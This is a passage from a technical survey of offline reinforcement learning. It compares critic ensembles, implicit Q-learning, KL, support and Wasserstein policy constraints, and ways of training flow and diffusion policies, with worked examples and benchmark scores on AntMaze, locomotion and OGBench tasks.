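|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 10 |
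| Walker2d | 20 (100 on expert data) | 10 |
| Hopper | 200 to 500 | 50 |

EDAC averaged 85.2, slightly above SAC-N. Its lead over SAC-N was largest on a robotic-hand dataset of only 5,000 transitions, where EDAC scored 52.1, behaviour cloning 25.8 and SAC-N 9.5. On Hopper, EDAC took 31 seconds per 1,000 updates, compared with 38 for CQL.

On expert Walker2d data, An and colleagues tried to spread the critics' values directly, using a term that rewards disagreement at recorded actions. The values either exploded or fell far too low, depending on the term's weight, and the best return was 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. In a useful ensemble, the critics' values need to differ much more on actions outside the data than on recorded ones. EDAC's critics had a standard deviation of 1.2 on recorded actions and 10.5 on random ones, while the version with the largest weight on the disagreement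 term had 10.6 and 15.1.

The number of critics also limits diversification, which matters for action chunks. The gradients of N critics can differ from their average in at most N − 1 independent directions. If ten critics score a chunk of forty numbers, all ten have the same slope at a given point in at least 31 independent directions. Small moves in those directions carry almost no penalty, however well the training term spreads the gradients out.

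### Why the critics should keep their own targets

SAC-N and EDAC train all their critics toward one pessimistic target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that this shared target can turn the pessimism penalty into a bonus.

Suppose the critics' own extrapolations have a standard deviation of 1 for an unseen action X and 4 for another unseen action Y. One recorded transition leads to Y, so its target contains Y's value. Suppose also that the network generalises negatively from that transition to X, and lowering the target by 1 raises X's value by 0.5. With ρ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty on Y lowers the shared target by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which raises X's value by 1.8. X's own penalty is 1, so its value ends up 0.8 higher than it would without pessimism.

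The remedy is to train critic i on the target r + γQ̄ᵢ(s′,a′), computed from its own values, and to apply the lower bound only when training the policy. In the example, each critic's error in its value for Y then carries over to its value for X. If the errors for X and Y are independent, the standard deviation for X is √(1² + 1.8²), or about 2.06. The penalty cannot become a bonus, because a standard deviation cannot be negative.

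Ghasemipour and colleagues proved the general version for infinitely wide networks. They also simulated linear critics on small random datasets, and in 221 of 1,000 runs the shared target gave at least one action a bonus.

Shared targets can also be too pessimistic, because they subtract a penalty at every step of bootstrapping. If each step adds disagreement with standard deviation σ, the total penalty approaches ρσ/(1 − γ), which is 100ρσ at γ = 0.99. With separate targets, each critic accumulates its own errors. If these are uncorrelated across steps, they partly cancel, and their total standard deviation is σ/√(1 − γ²), or about 7σ, which gives a penalty of about 7ρσ. By this estimate, ρ = 0.5 with shared targets is about as pessimistic as ρ = 7 with separate ones.

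Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), the method of Ghasemipour and colleagues, gives each critic its own target and uses a ρ of 4 or 8. With 64 critics it scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two large AntMaze datasets, where CQL had reached about 15. With four critics it scored 46.8 and 58.2. When they changed two lines of code so that the critics shared a target, the agent failed completely in AntMaze with either ensemble size.

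The locomotion results are less one-sided. With four critics, training every critic on the shared minimum worked as well as MSG, but with 64 critics it did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. An and colleagues got good results on the same robots with far larger ensembles that shared a target. They tuned the ensemble size for each robot, which may explain the difference. They did not test AntMaze.

MSG sometimes needs an extra term like CQL's. Ghasemipour and colleagues found it necessary when the data came only from experts, and on robots such as Hopper, where small deviations can hurt performance. If the dataset contains no bad actions, the critics have no examples of them to learn from, and may all give a high value to a bad action they haven't seen.

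Training also ran about nine times slower with 64 separate networks than with one. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights need less compute. They were competitive on locomotion but failed in AntMaze with most settings.

### Ensembles with a diffusion policy

*Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) combines a diffusion policy with 64 critics, each trained on its own targets, as in MSG. The policy's loss has a behaviour-cloning term, a term that favours actions for which the mean of the critics' estimates minus four standard deviations is high, and a small bonus for randomness (entropy). Taking the minimum of the estimates instead would require roughly 20,000 critics to reach four standard deviations below the mean.

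Their method averaged 86.7 over the six AntMaze datasets, compared with 69.6 for Diffusion-QL. On locomotion, the difference was only 89.9 to 88.0. The ablations on the four medium and large mazes indicate where the improvement came from:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2 critics | 63.3 |
| 4 critics | 74.0 |
| 64 critics | 85.2 |
| 64 critics, no entropy bonus | 81.5 |

The ensemble mattered much more than the entropy bonus. MSG, which has the same number of critics but no diffusion policy, averaged 80.6 on these four mazes, almost the same as the diffusion policy without its entropy bonus. However, MSG's settings were tuned for each maze, while Zhang and colleagues kept theirs mostly fixed. Most of the gain over Diffusion-QL in AntMaze therefore seems to come from the critics. Going from 2 critics to 64 lengthened training by only about 16%, whereas replacing a Gaussian policy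 with the diffusion policy lengthened it by about 70%.

### Implicit Q-learning

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) presents a method that never uses unseen actions in the critic's targets. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' one-step method also avoids them, but its critic learns the value of the behaviour policy, including that policy's mistakes. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) instead estimates the value of the best action in the data for each state.

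It trains a second network, V(s), to predict an expectile of the recorded actions' scores. An expectile is a lopsided average. V minimises the average of L(Q(s,a) − V(s)) over recorded actions, where

L(u) = κu² if u is positive, and (1 − κ)u² if u is negative

Kostrikov and colleagues call the expectile level τ, but it is κ here because τ already stands for the inverse temperature. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

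κ · average of max(Q − V, 0) = (1 − κ) · average of max(V − Q, 0)

At κ = 0.5, scores above and below V have equal weight, so V is their mean. At κ = 0.9, scores above V count nine times as much as scores below it, which raises V. As κ approaches 1, V approaches the highest score among the recorded actions.

The behaviour policy in the earlier example picks an action with a score of 1 in 90% of cases and an action with a score of 2 in the other 10%. At κ = 0.9 the condition is 0.9 × 0.1 × (2 − V) = 0.1 × 0.9 × (V − 1), so V = 1.5. At κ = 0.5, V is 1.1, and at κ = 0.99 it is 1.92. If the better action makes up only 1% of the data, V is 1.08 at κ = 0.9, so κ must be very close to 1 for V to approach the score of a rare good action. An unseen action that the critic scores at 9 has no effect on V, because the loss never evaluates the critic at that action.

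The critic then trains on the target r + γV(s′), with an ordinary squared error. No policy appears in either loss.

IQL uses a separate network V so that lucky transitions do not inflate an action's value. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.1 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. Its true value is 1, ignoring the discount, but a critic that took an expectile of its own targets at κ = 0.9 would value it at 5. IQL instead trains the critic with squared error, which averages over the possible next states, and then V takes the expectile only over actions.

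Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, with exact fitting, V never exceeds the value of the best policy within the data and converges to it as κ approaches 1. But in a continuous state space, the dataset rarely contains the same state twice, so V has to combine actions from similar states. A high κ then also favours recorded actions whose values the critic overestimates. Kostrikov and colleagues used κ = 0.9 in AntMaze and 0.7 for locomotion. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high expectile reduced IQL's total return by 16.2%.

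IQL is most useful when a good route has to be stitched together from parts of poor ones. Over six AntMaze datasets, its total score was 378, compared with 304 for CQL and 125 for the one-step method, which scored zero in both large mazes. Over nine locomotion datasets, all three methods scored between 685 and 699 in total. IQL trained in 20 minutes, while CQL took 80.

### The unseen actions return during policy extraction

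IQL still needs a policy, which Kostrikov and colleagues obtain by weighted behaviour cloning. Each recorded action has weight exp( τ(Q(s,a) − V(s)) ), capped at 100. Without the cap, the ideal result is the reweighted behaviour policy from the first section. Both critic training and this step evaluate the critic only on recorded actions.

Other ways of extracting a policy from the same critic don't have this protection. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) notes that a policy can instead follow the critic's gradient, with a cloning term to keep it near the data. The gradient depends on the critic's values around the policy's own actions, where IQL has never trained it and nothing lowers its estimates. Even at a recorded action, the loss determines the critic's value but not its slope in directions the data don't cover. The PARS experiments found that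 critics trained this way can also give their highest values to actions near the edge of the allowed range. IQL keeps these errors out of the bootstrapped targets, but a policy that follows the gradient can still exploit them.

Implicit diffusion Q-learning (IDQL) trains a diffusion model to imitate the data, samples several actions from it, and uses an IQL critic to choose among them. The samples stay close to the data as long as the model is accurate. In the AntMaze comparison by Zhang and colleagues, IDQL averaged 79.1 and IQL 63.0, so IQL's original policy extraction method had not used all the information in the critic.

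Park and colleagues built a flow version, IFQL, which also selects among samples. It has had mixed results against methods whose critics train on the policy's own actions. On five tasks where a robot arm moves two cubes, the scores in *Value Flows* (2025) average 6 for IQL, 14 for IFQL and 29 for flow Q-learning, which trains its policy on the critic's gradient. Flow Q-learning changes both how the critic is trained and how the policy is extracted, so these scores don't show the effect of each change alone.

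### What recent flow policies use

Much recent work on flow policies has returned to critics that evaluate the policy's own actions, usually with an ensemble. Li and Levine (2026), in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, use ten critics with a shared pessimistic target for both their method and the baselines. They set ρ = 0.5 except in the large maze for a humanoid robot, where ρ = 0 worked better. One would expect this exception if shared penalties build up over long tasks.

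Li and Levine's basic method averaged 44 across 50 OGBench tasks, and IFQL averaged 34. But IFQL had the highest score of any method in both humanoid mazes, with 86 in the medium maze and 24 in the large one. Keeping the policy's actions out of the targets may still be an advantage in long tasks, where errors have more steps to build up. In Li and Levine's sensitivity tests, a large ensemble helped, but the choice of τ had a bigger effect.

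Shared targets failed for Ghasemipour and colleagues in AntMaze, but they do not always fail. Li and Levine's ρ is much smaller than MSG's, and a separate constraint also keeps their flow policy near the data, so there is less overestimation for the critics to prevent.

Other designs vary in how pessimistic they are. *QPILOTS* (2026) steers a flow policy toward high-value actions. It also trains on a pessimistic ensemble target and draws the next action from the steered policy, so the critic evaluates the kind of action the agent will take. *Guided Flow Policy* (2025) uses only two critics and takes their mean by default, or their minimum for AntMaze.

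*Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem and Ghogho, 2026) combines an ensemble with an expectile. Its targets sum four recorded rewards before bootstrapping, which speeds up learning but undervalues a good action if the recorded actions after it were poor. An upper expectile of κ = 0.8 gives more weight to the better continuations, while the ensemble's lower bound can still penalise unseen actions where bootstrapping begins.

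The method applies the expectile directly to the critic's targets, so lucky outcomes can again inflate them. The ideal critic provably never exceeds the true optimal values in a deterministic environment, but in a random one the bound at κ = 0.8 allows luck to raise a target by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Across 27 manipulation and navigation tasks, the method was competitive with Long-Horizon Q-learning and gained more from a ten-critic ensemble. Long-Horizon Q-learning instead penalises violations of inequalities that optimal values must satisfy along a recorded run.

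In *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026) study a critic that is itself a flow model and turns a random number into a value over several steps. Training this critic to represent the whole distribution of possible returns lowered the success rate from 52% to 30% in the large humanoid maze and from 86% to 74% in the giant AntMaze, and made no difference on two other tasks. Agrawalla and colleagues instead attribute the critic's advantage to later steps correcting errors made in earlier ones, and to internal features that adapt more easily as the targets change. They argue that ordinary critics lack both properties, even in an ensemble. These properties help the critic fit its targets, but they provide no new evidence about actions missing from the dataset.

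## Choosing how to hold the policy near the data

None of the critics described so far is reliable on every unseen action, so most offline methods also restrict the policy. These methods differ in how they define closeness to the data. A KL penalty limits how much the policy's action probabilities may differ from those of the behaviour policy μ. A support constraint only rules out actions that μ takes rarely or never. A Wasserstein penalty limits how far the policy may move actions from those μ takes, and some flow policies instead limit the noise from which an action starts.

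### What each constraint allows

Suppose the behaviour policy μ chooses the best action in some state 10% of the time. A policy that always takes that action has a KL divergence from μ of ln 10 = 2.30 nats. If μ chooses it only 1% of the time, the divergence is 4.61 nats. The divergence depends on how rare the action is under μ, not on how good it is. If the critic scores the best action 2 and every other action 1, always taking the best action beats imitating μ under the regularised objective only when τ exceeds 2.56 in the first case and 4.65 in the second.

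Now take another state, where the action with a 10% share is a bad one that the critic overrates. Always taking it also gives a KL divergence from μ of 2.30 nats. A limit loose enough to allow the right action in the first state therefore also allows the bad action in the second. Similarly, with continuous actions, confining the policy to a region that holds a share m of μ gives a divergence of at least log(1/m).

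A support constraint forbids any action whose probability under μ is below some threshold ε and leaves the policy free to choose among the rest. At ε = 5%, the policy can choose the good action with a 10% share without penalty, but not the one with a 1% share, however good it is. It can also choose the false peak with a 10% share, so the critic has to be accurate for every action above the threshold, including those with few examples.

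The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the actions of one policy to turn them into those of another. The version used here, W₂, takes the root of the mean squared distance. It differs sharply from KL in the obstacle example, where half the drivers steered −1 and half +1:

| New policy | KL | Support constraint | W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always steer +1 | 0.69 | allowed | 1.41 |
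| Shift every action by 0.1 | infinite | forbidden | 0.10 |
| Always steer 0, into the obstacle | infinite | forbidden | 1.00 |

By Wasserstein distance, hitting the obstacle every time is a smaller change than always passing it on the right. The distance does allow small refinements of recorded actions, which are often harmless and sometimes useful. It also allows small steps off the thin surface on which recorded action chunks lie, where the critic's slope may be arbitrary. (The infinities become large finite numbers in practice, because a fitted model of μ gives every action a little probability.)

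### BEAR, BRAC and the methods that followed

The case for support constraints goes back to Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, which introduced the method BEAR. If the behaviour policy is nearly uniform, they point out, a policy that has to match it will act nearly at random, even though such data may be enough to learn a good policy. Their theory bounds the eventual loss by

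γ/(1 − γ)² · C·δ + α/(1 − γ)

Here δ measures the critic's one-step error for the worst policy the constraint allows, C measures how far the allowed policies can move from the recorded states, and α is the one-step loss from excluding the best policy. Loosening the constraint lowers α but raises C and δ. At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the critic-error term by 9,900 and α by 100, so it gives critic error far more weight.

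BEAR estimates how close the learned policy is to the behaviour policy using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs only samples from each. A kernel k(a,b) gives a similarity close to 1 for neighbouring actions and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared MMD is the sum of the average similarities within each policy's samples, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. BEAR adjusts the weight of the MMD penalty during training to keep the MMD below 0.05.

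MMD is only loosely connected to support. If the data contain two actions and the policy always takes the one with a 10% share, the squared MMD is 1.62(1 − k), where k is the similarity of the two actions. So MMD still penalises a policy for preferring a rare action, unless that action resembles the common one. Kumar and colleagues rely on a numerical finding that, with few samples, MMD behaves roughly as if μ were uniform over its support. That would reduce the squared MMD in this example to 0.5(1 − k), but not to zero.

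On medium-quality data, BEAR clearly beat BCQ, which often did about as well as behaviour cloning. BEAR also learned from random and near-optimal data, while BCQ failed on random data. When Kumar and colleagues replaced BEAR's MMD constraint with a KL constraint, the algorithm did well in some cases, such as on optimal data, but worse on medium-quality data from Hopper and Walker2d, even after they tuned the constraint by hand.

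Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the choice of divergence matters. Their framework, behaviour regularised actor-critic (BRAC), lets researchers change one component at a time. They used four simulated robots with five datasets each, and searched over six policy learning rates and five regularisation strengths for every variant. MMD, Wasserstein distance and two ways of estimating KL all performed about equally well. Two divergences designed to match supports brought no clear benefit.

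"Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning" also reports that BEAR almost never met its own MMD threshold. The penalty weight therefore kept rising during training, so BEAR in effect used a large fixed penalty, and a tuned fixed weight did slightly better. Using two critics was sometimes much better than using one, but using four gave little further improvement.

Wu and colleagues warn that KL looks worse than MMD when it is run with settings that suit MMD. This can't fully explain their disagreement with the BEAR paper, which did tune KL. A better explanation may be Wu and colleagues' conjecture that noise in these datasets varies the states more than the actions within each state. Cases where the good action is rare would then seldom arise, and the comparison would reveal little about datasets that contain several behaviours in the same state. Every variant also drew ten actions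 at test time and executed the one with the highest critic score, which could hide differences between the policies.

One choice did make a small, consistent difference. The penalty can apply only when training the policy, or it can also enter the critic's target:

r + γ [ Q̄(s′,a′) − α · D(π, μ) ]

where D is the divergence at s′. The second version, called a value penalty, lowers the value of actions that lead to states where the policy will have to depart from the data later. It did slightly better in most cases but was slightly more sensitive to its settings. Like an ensemble's penalty in a shared target, it builds up through bootstrapping. *FOCAL* (2020), which trains one agent across several tasks, reports very large negative values with a value penalty and realistic values with a penalty on the policy alone. But penalising only the policy does not guarantee a stable critic, since *BRAC+*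 (2021) proves that the values can still diverge under mild assumptions.

#### TD3+BC and ReBRAC

TD3+BC, published by Fujimoto and Gu in 2021, reduced the approach to a single extra term. Its policy outputs one action per state, and Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Q-Learning*, give its loss as

−λ · average of Q(s, π(s)) + average of ‖π(s) − a‖², with λ = α / average of |Q(s,a)|

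Dividing by the average size of Q makes α less dependent on the task, because doubling every reward also doubles the values and leaves the balance between the two terms unchanged. It also limits the damage when all the critic's values inflate together. However, the divisor depends on the level of the values, while the choice of action depends only on the differences between them. For example, if values average 0.5, γ = 0.99 and episodes never end, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 100. The best actions stay the same, but λ shrinks about 200-fold and the policy moves almost all the way to imitation.

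For a policy with one action per state, the squared error equals the squared W₂ distance from the data. This distance is smallest at the mean of the recorded actions, so in the obstacle example the penalty pulls the policy toward 0.

*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced ReBRAC, which brought back the value penalty and gave the policy and the critic separate penalty coefficients. The critic's penalty compares the policy's next action with the next action in the dataset. Separate coefficients make sense because the policy's penalty controls how far the agent strays from the data when it acts, while the critic's penalty controls how much straying later lowers the critic's targets, an effect that accumulates over many steps.

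ReBRAC is still hard to beat on D4RL, the older benchmark. In the comparison by Houssaini and colleagues, it averaged 76, ahead of their one-step generative policy at 72 and flow Q-learning (FQL) at 66. The order can change on tasks with more varied behaviour. When a four-legged robot had to dribble a ball, for example, ReBRAC scored 0 and FQL scored 60.

### Bounding the noise

In *ReFORM*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) return to the support constraint and try to enforce it without a penalty. They prove that a finite KL divergence keeps the policy within the support of μ, but that a policy can stay within the support and still have an arbitrarily large KL divergence, so a KL limit is stricter than necessary. A Wasserstein limit, however small, does not guarantee that the policy stays within the support unless the support already includes every action.

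ReFORM builds the constraint into the policy:

1. Train a behaviour flow whose starting noise is uniform inside a ball of fixed radius, instead of Gaussian.
2. Train a second flow, the noise generator, to produce starting noise that leads to actions with high critic scores. Whenever one of its steps would leave the ball, remove the part of the step that points outward.
3. To act, run the noise generator and feed its output to the behaviour flow.

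Every action then comes from noise that the behaviour flow could also have sampled. The policy can choose a rare good action every time without being penalised, and there is no penalty weight to tune. The noise must come from a bounded ball, because a Gaussian gives some density to every noise vector, however extreme. When Zhang and colleagues used unbounded Gaussian noise for both flows, the method learned nothing.

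The guarantee concerns the support of the fitted flow, though, not the data's. Because a flow is a continuous map, if some noise maps to −1 and some to +1, noise in between must map to actions in between. In the earlier four-step example, starting noise of 0.01 ended at 0.11, close to the obstacle. A cloned policy draws such noise very rarely, but a noise generator that follows an overestimating critic can produce it every time. KL would at least impose a large penalty on this, because such noise is so rare. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ReFORM inherits any out-of-distribution actions the behaviour flow produces.

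ReFORM had the best overall distribution of scores across 40 OGBench tasks, both with clean data from an expert policy and with noisy data from a very poor one. It used the same settings throughout, but each result rests on only three seeds. With expert data, it learned more slowly than penalised methods because nothing pulled it toward the expert's most common actions.

### A KL budget for the whole path

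KL is hard to apply to a diffusion or flow policy because the probability of a finished action is hard to compute. BDPO, a method from 2025, instead measures KL along the diffusion path. If each denoising step adds fresh noise, its output is Gaussian, and the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same spread σ is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Adding these terms over the steps gives the divergence between whole paths. This is never smaller than the divergence between the final actions, so limiting it also limits how far the final actions can diverge.

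Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, apply the same idea to a flow policy trained by adjoint matching, which uses the critic's gradient without differentiating through the sampling steps. During training, their method (TRQAM) replaces the flow's deterministic path with a random one. For the cloned policy, this leaves the distribution of actions unchanged. If v is the trained velocity field, v_μ the cloned one and h the step length, the path divergence is approximately

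average over paths of Σ h · u/(1 − u) · ‖v − v_μ‖²

The factor u/(1 − u) is 0.11 at u = 0.1 and 9 at u = 0.9, so a change late in the path is weighted about 80 times as heavily as the same change early on, when more of the noise is still to come. Adjoint matching already computes the difference v − v_μ, so the estimate takes little extra computation.

A multiplier λ, which plays the part of 1/τ, then keeps the divergence near a chosen budget:

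λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (measured KL − budget) )

If the policy has moved too far, λ rises and the next updates are more cautious. If it has room to spare, λ falls.

Dong and colleagues motivate this with a lemma about a critic whose error is at most ε for every action. The total variation distance between the policy it produces and the one the true critic would produce is at most ½(e^(2τε) − 1), which they describe as exponential amplification. That description is too strong, because total variation cannot exceed 1 and the bound passes 1 once τε is above 0.55. Their lemma also limits the KL divergence between the two policies to 2τε, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation is at most √(τε). However, the relative probability of a single action that the critic overrates can grow exponentially.

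Their experiments are better evidence that a fixed temperature can be dangerous. On a simulated task where a robot arm picks up a can, the training loss of ordinary adjoint matching rose above 10²⁰, and success fell from over 80% to almost zero. TRQAM stayed stable. On two OGBench tasks, adjusting the weight to meet a budget worked much better than fixing it, the opposite of BRAC's result for BEAR. The results may differ because BEAR's threshold was almost never attainable.

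How λ enters the training also matters. TRQAM uses it to scale the correction inside the sampling process. When Dong and colleagues instead added λ times the divergence to the loss, a strong signal from the critic pushed the policy's divergence well past its budget of 0.1, and the success rate fell.

TRQAM averaged 68% across 50 OGBench tasks, compared with 46% for DSRL, which trains a noise policy for a behaviour flow, and 35% for ordinary adjoint matching. On the larger button puzzle, TRQAM reached 99%, DSRL 61% and ordinary adjoint matching 1%. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, because Dong and colleagues chose TRQAM's budget for their own setup, which begins with 300,000 steps of cloning, but took the competitors' settings from Li and Levine. In Li and Levine's own experiments, adjoint matching averaged 44%. Still, *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) treats TRQAM as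 the strongest baseline in its family.

The budget does not solve the false-peak problem. TRQAM averages the divergence over a batch of states, so a budget of 1 nat lets the policy move 2.30 nats in 43% of states if it doesn't move in the rest. Dong and colleagues prove that as τ increases, the KL in a given state grows at a rate of τ times the variance of the critic's scores under the policy. That variance rises when the critic greatly overrates an action, so the policy tends to use more of the budget in states with such errors.

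### Whether explicit penalties are too cautious

In *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object to penalties altogether. They argue that a single coefficient usually sets the penalty for both the critic and the policy, although the two may need different strengths. They also argue that KL-based methods keep the policy within the support of the data, so it cannot find better actions just outside it.

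Value gradient flow (VGF) uses no penalty, and the only policy it trains is a cloned one. In each state, it draws five actions from the clone and moves them towards higher critic values for a few steps. Each action follows a weighted average of the critic's gradients at all five, with nearby actions counting more. For the critic's targets, VGF averages the values of the five moved actions. When acting, it executes the one with the highest score. The number of steps can differ between training and acting. With zero steps when acting, VGF reduces to best-of-N.

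Xu and colleagues prove that VGF can leave the support of the behaviour policy, and they consider this an advantage. Zhang and colleagues consider it a failure and designed ReFORM to prevent it. Each paper illustrates its view with a favourable two-dimensional example. In the VGF example, the data come from mediocre regions and the true reward is higher just beyond them, so moving outward helps. In the ReFORM example, the score rises toward two corners, and a policy with a Wasserstein penalty moves toward them and leaves the data.

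The two methods produce the same policies in the earlier Gaussian example, where the critic had learned Q(a) = a. The critic's slope is 1 everywhere, so if all the actions move together, L steps of size ε turn μ from Normal(0, 1) into Normal(Lε, 1). This matches the KL-regularised policy, Normal(τ, 1), when Lε = τ, so both methods start to fail at the same distance from the data. The methods differ when the critic's slope varies or the data form separate clusters, but in both the user has to decide how far the policy can move from the data.

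VGF's limit on movement is weak. Xu and colleagues' theorem bounds the squared MMD from μ by a quantity proportional to the number of steps, the step size and the critic's maximum slope. With a kernel of width 1, five steps of 0.2 and a maximum slope of 10, the bound is more than 12, although a squared MMD with this kernel cannot exceed 2. Steep false peaks make the bound even looser. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Q-VGM*, which fine-tunes a robot policy, by limiting the number of steps and giving each a fixed length whatever the slope, so an action can never move further than the number of steps times that length. They argue that the size of a critic's gradient does not necessarily show how reliable that gradient is.

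VGF's results are strong but uneven. These OGBench scores average five tasks per row, and the last column gives the steps used in training:

| Environment | ReBRAC | FQL | VGF | VGF steps × size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 12 | 29 | 70 | 1 × 0.05 |
| Small button puzzle | 21 | 30 | 75 | 5 × 0.1 |
| Large button puzzle | 14 | 17 | 45 | 5 × 0.1 |
| Large humanoid maze | 2 | 4 | 15 | 1 × 0.05 |
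| Giant AntMaze | 26 | 9 | 3 | 5 × 0.1 |

On D4RL, VGF averaged 89 over the six AntMaze datasets and FQL 84. On locomotion it averaged 89, about the same as Diffusion-QL.

These comparisons do not establish that explicit penalties are too cautious, because VGF also differs from its competitors in how it computes targets and selects actions. The gain with two cubes came from a single small training step per action, so leaving the data may explain little of it. TRQAM, which has an explicit KL limit, has higher reported scores than VGF in all five of these environments, including 41 in the giant AntMaze. That comparison is not fair either, since TRQAM trained on ten times as much data in some environments and used action chunks for manipulation, but it makes it hard to argue that a KL limit is what holds these policies back. Xu and colleagues report that extra steps when acting help if the critic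 generalises well and the data are poor, and that the best number of steps depends on the dataset.

### Choosing the strength

In BRAC's experiments, the strength of the penalty and the policy's learning rate mattered more than the choice of divergence, so a sweep should vary both, with penalty strengths spaced by a constant factor. Wu and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 for KL, but 3 to 300 for MMD, and a good value for one divergence does not carry over to another. For VGF, the corresponding settings are the number of training steps and their size.

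A KL budget is easier to interpret than a penalty weight. A budget of K nats in a state lets the policy always take an action that has probability e^(−K) under μ. A budget of 0.5 can raise an action's probability from 10% to about 50%, while a budget of 4 lets the policy always take an action that has a probability of 1.8% under μ. Rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to every value does not change the ideal policy for a given budget. Rescaling does change it for a fixed τ, and adding a constant changes it for TD3+BC's normalised loss. Dong and colleagues tested budgets from 0.5 to 4 in steps of 0.5. Tight budgets were best in most environments, but success on the large button puzzle kept rising with the budget, which they attribute to its much larger state space.

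The best penalty strength usually falls as the data get worse. Zhang and colleagues ran FQL with the penalty at its tuned strength, a tenth of that and ten times that. The tuned strength did best of the three on clean data, but its performance dropped significantly on noisy data, where the weakest penalty was the best of the three and second only to ReFORM.

However, poor data do not always justify a weak penalty. A policy has more room to improve by departing from poor data, but departing is safe only if the data cover a wide enough range of actions, and a single mediocre controller covers far less than random actions do. With narrow, mediocre data, there may be no penalty strength that improves much on imitation.

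Finding the best value usually requires a simulator. Dong and colleagues chose each budget by running policies on two of the five tasks in each environment. Wu and colleagues tested the critic's average score as a substitute and found it a poor guide to the true return, even when the critic's values had not diverged. In the Gaussian example, choosing τ by that score would always select the largest τ tried. The choice is even harder with small datasets, where Wu and colleagues struggled in preliminary tests to find any setting that worked consistently across random seeds. A sweep that runs each strength only once can therefore easily select a setting that did well because of a lucky seed.

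## Training the policy on the critic's gradient

A constraint limits how far the policy may move from the data, but a training procedure still has to find better actions within that limit. It can use the critic's scores to rank actions it already has, and the critic's gradient ∇ₐQ(s,a) to find the direction in which a small change to an action raises the score fastest. For an action chunk of forty numbers, the critic gives one score, but its gradient contains a slope for each number. These slopes are less reliable than the scores because the TD loss fits only the critic's values.

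### Methods that only rank recorded actions

Advantage weighting, the weighted cloning that implicit Q-learning uses to extract its policy, carries over to flow policies with little change. The same weight, capped at 100, multiplies each recorded action's flow-matching loss, so the policy update takes little more compute than cloning. Without the cap, the ideal solution is still the tilted policy, which is the behaviour policy reweighted as μ·exp(τQ)/Z. But advantage weighting does badly in practice, and had the lowest average score, 8, of the methods Li and Levine compared on 50 OGBench tasks.

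Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, had already found that weighted cloning makes poor use of a critic. They varied the amount of data for the critic and for the policy separately, in 15,488 runs over eight environments. Their critics came from implicit Q-learning (IQL), the one-step method and a contrastive method for reaching goals. From each critic they extracted policies in three ways: weighted cloning, following the critic's gradient with a cloning term, and picking the best of several samples from a clone. These are some of the scores, averaged over all the data sizes. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

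| Task and critic | Weighted cloning | Gradient with cloning | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data, one-step | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| AntMaze with varying goals, IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Large AntMaze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large AntMaze, one-step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient did at least as well as weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. The choice of extraction method often mattered more than the choice of critic. The exception was the large AntMaze, where every extraction method scored zero with the one-step critic.

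Park and colleagues give three reasons why weighted cloning is weak. First, it can only interpolate between recorded actions, whereas the gradient can move the policy slightly beyond them. Second, it wastes data at high τ. If a thousand transitions each have weight e² and one has weight e¹⁰, that one accounts for 75% of the total, and the policy overfits to it. (The cap of 100 would cut its share to about 1%, but would also discard most of the critic's preference.) Third, all the weights are positive, so the loss rewards the policy for reproducing bad actions too, only less strongly. In a continuous state space, each state usually appears once, with a single action, so a sufficiently expressive network can memorise every pair, and the weights no longer matter. A flow policy is especially prone to this because it is very expressive.

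Advantage conditioning also uses only the ranking. It labels recorded actions as good or not and trains a flow that takes the label as an input. Frans and colleagues (2025) combine this with guidance, which extrapolates from the ordinary clone's velocity v_μ toward the velocity v₁ for good actions:

v = v_μ + w(v₁ − v_μ)

At w = 1 the policy imitates the good actions, and larger values of w exaggerate the difference between good actions and the rest. As Li and Levine point out, adding velocities in this way does not generally produce the intended distribution. It can also take the policy outside the data, even though it doesn't use the critic's gradient. If the clone is Normal(0,1) and the good actions are Normal(1,1), the guided policy is Normal(w,1), so w = 4 does exactly as badly as τ = 4 did in the earlier Gaussian example, where the critic had learned the straight line Q(a) = a.

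There are two reasons for caution about the gradient's advantage in these experiments. Park and colleagues tuned the strength of the cloning term separately for every combination of data sizes, so their scores don't show the effect of setting it too low. They also tested only critics trained without the policy. When the policy supplies the actions for the critic's targets, as in most recent methods, an action that the critic overvalues also corrupts the next round of targets.

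### Getting the gradient into a multi-step policy

With a Gaussian policy, the gradient passes from the critic through the action directly into the policy network. A flow policy runs its network many times to produce one action, and the critic scores only the final output. The main methods differ in how they get the gradient to the earlier steps.

#### Backpropagation through every step

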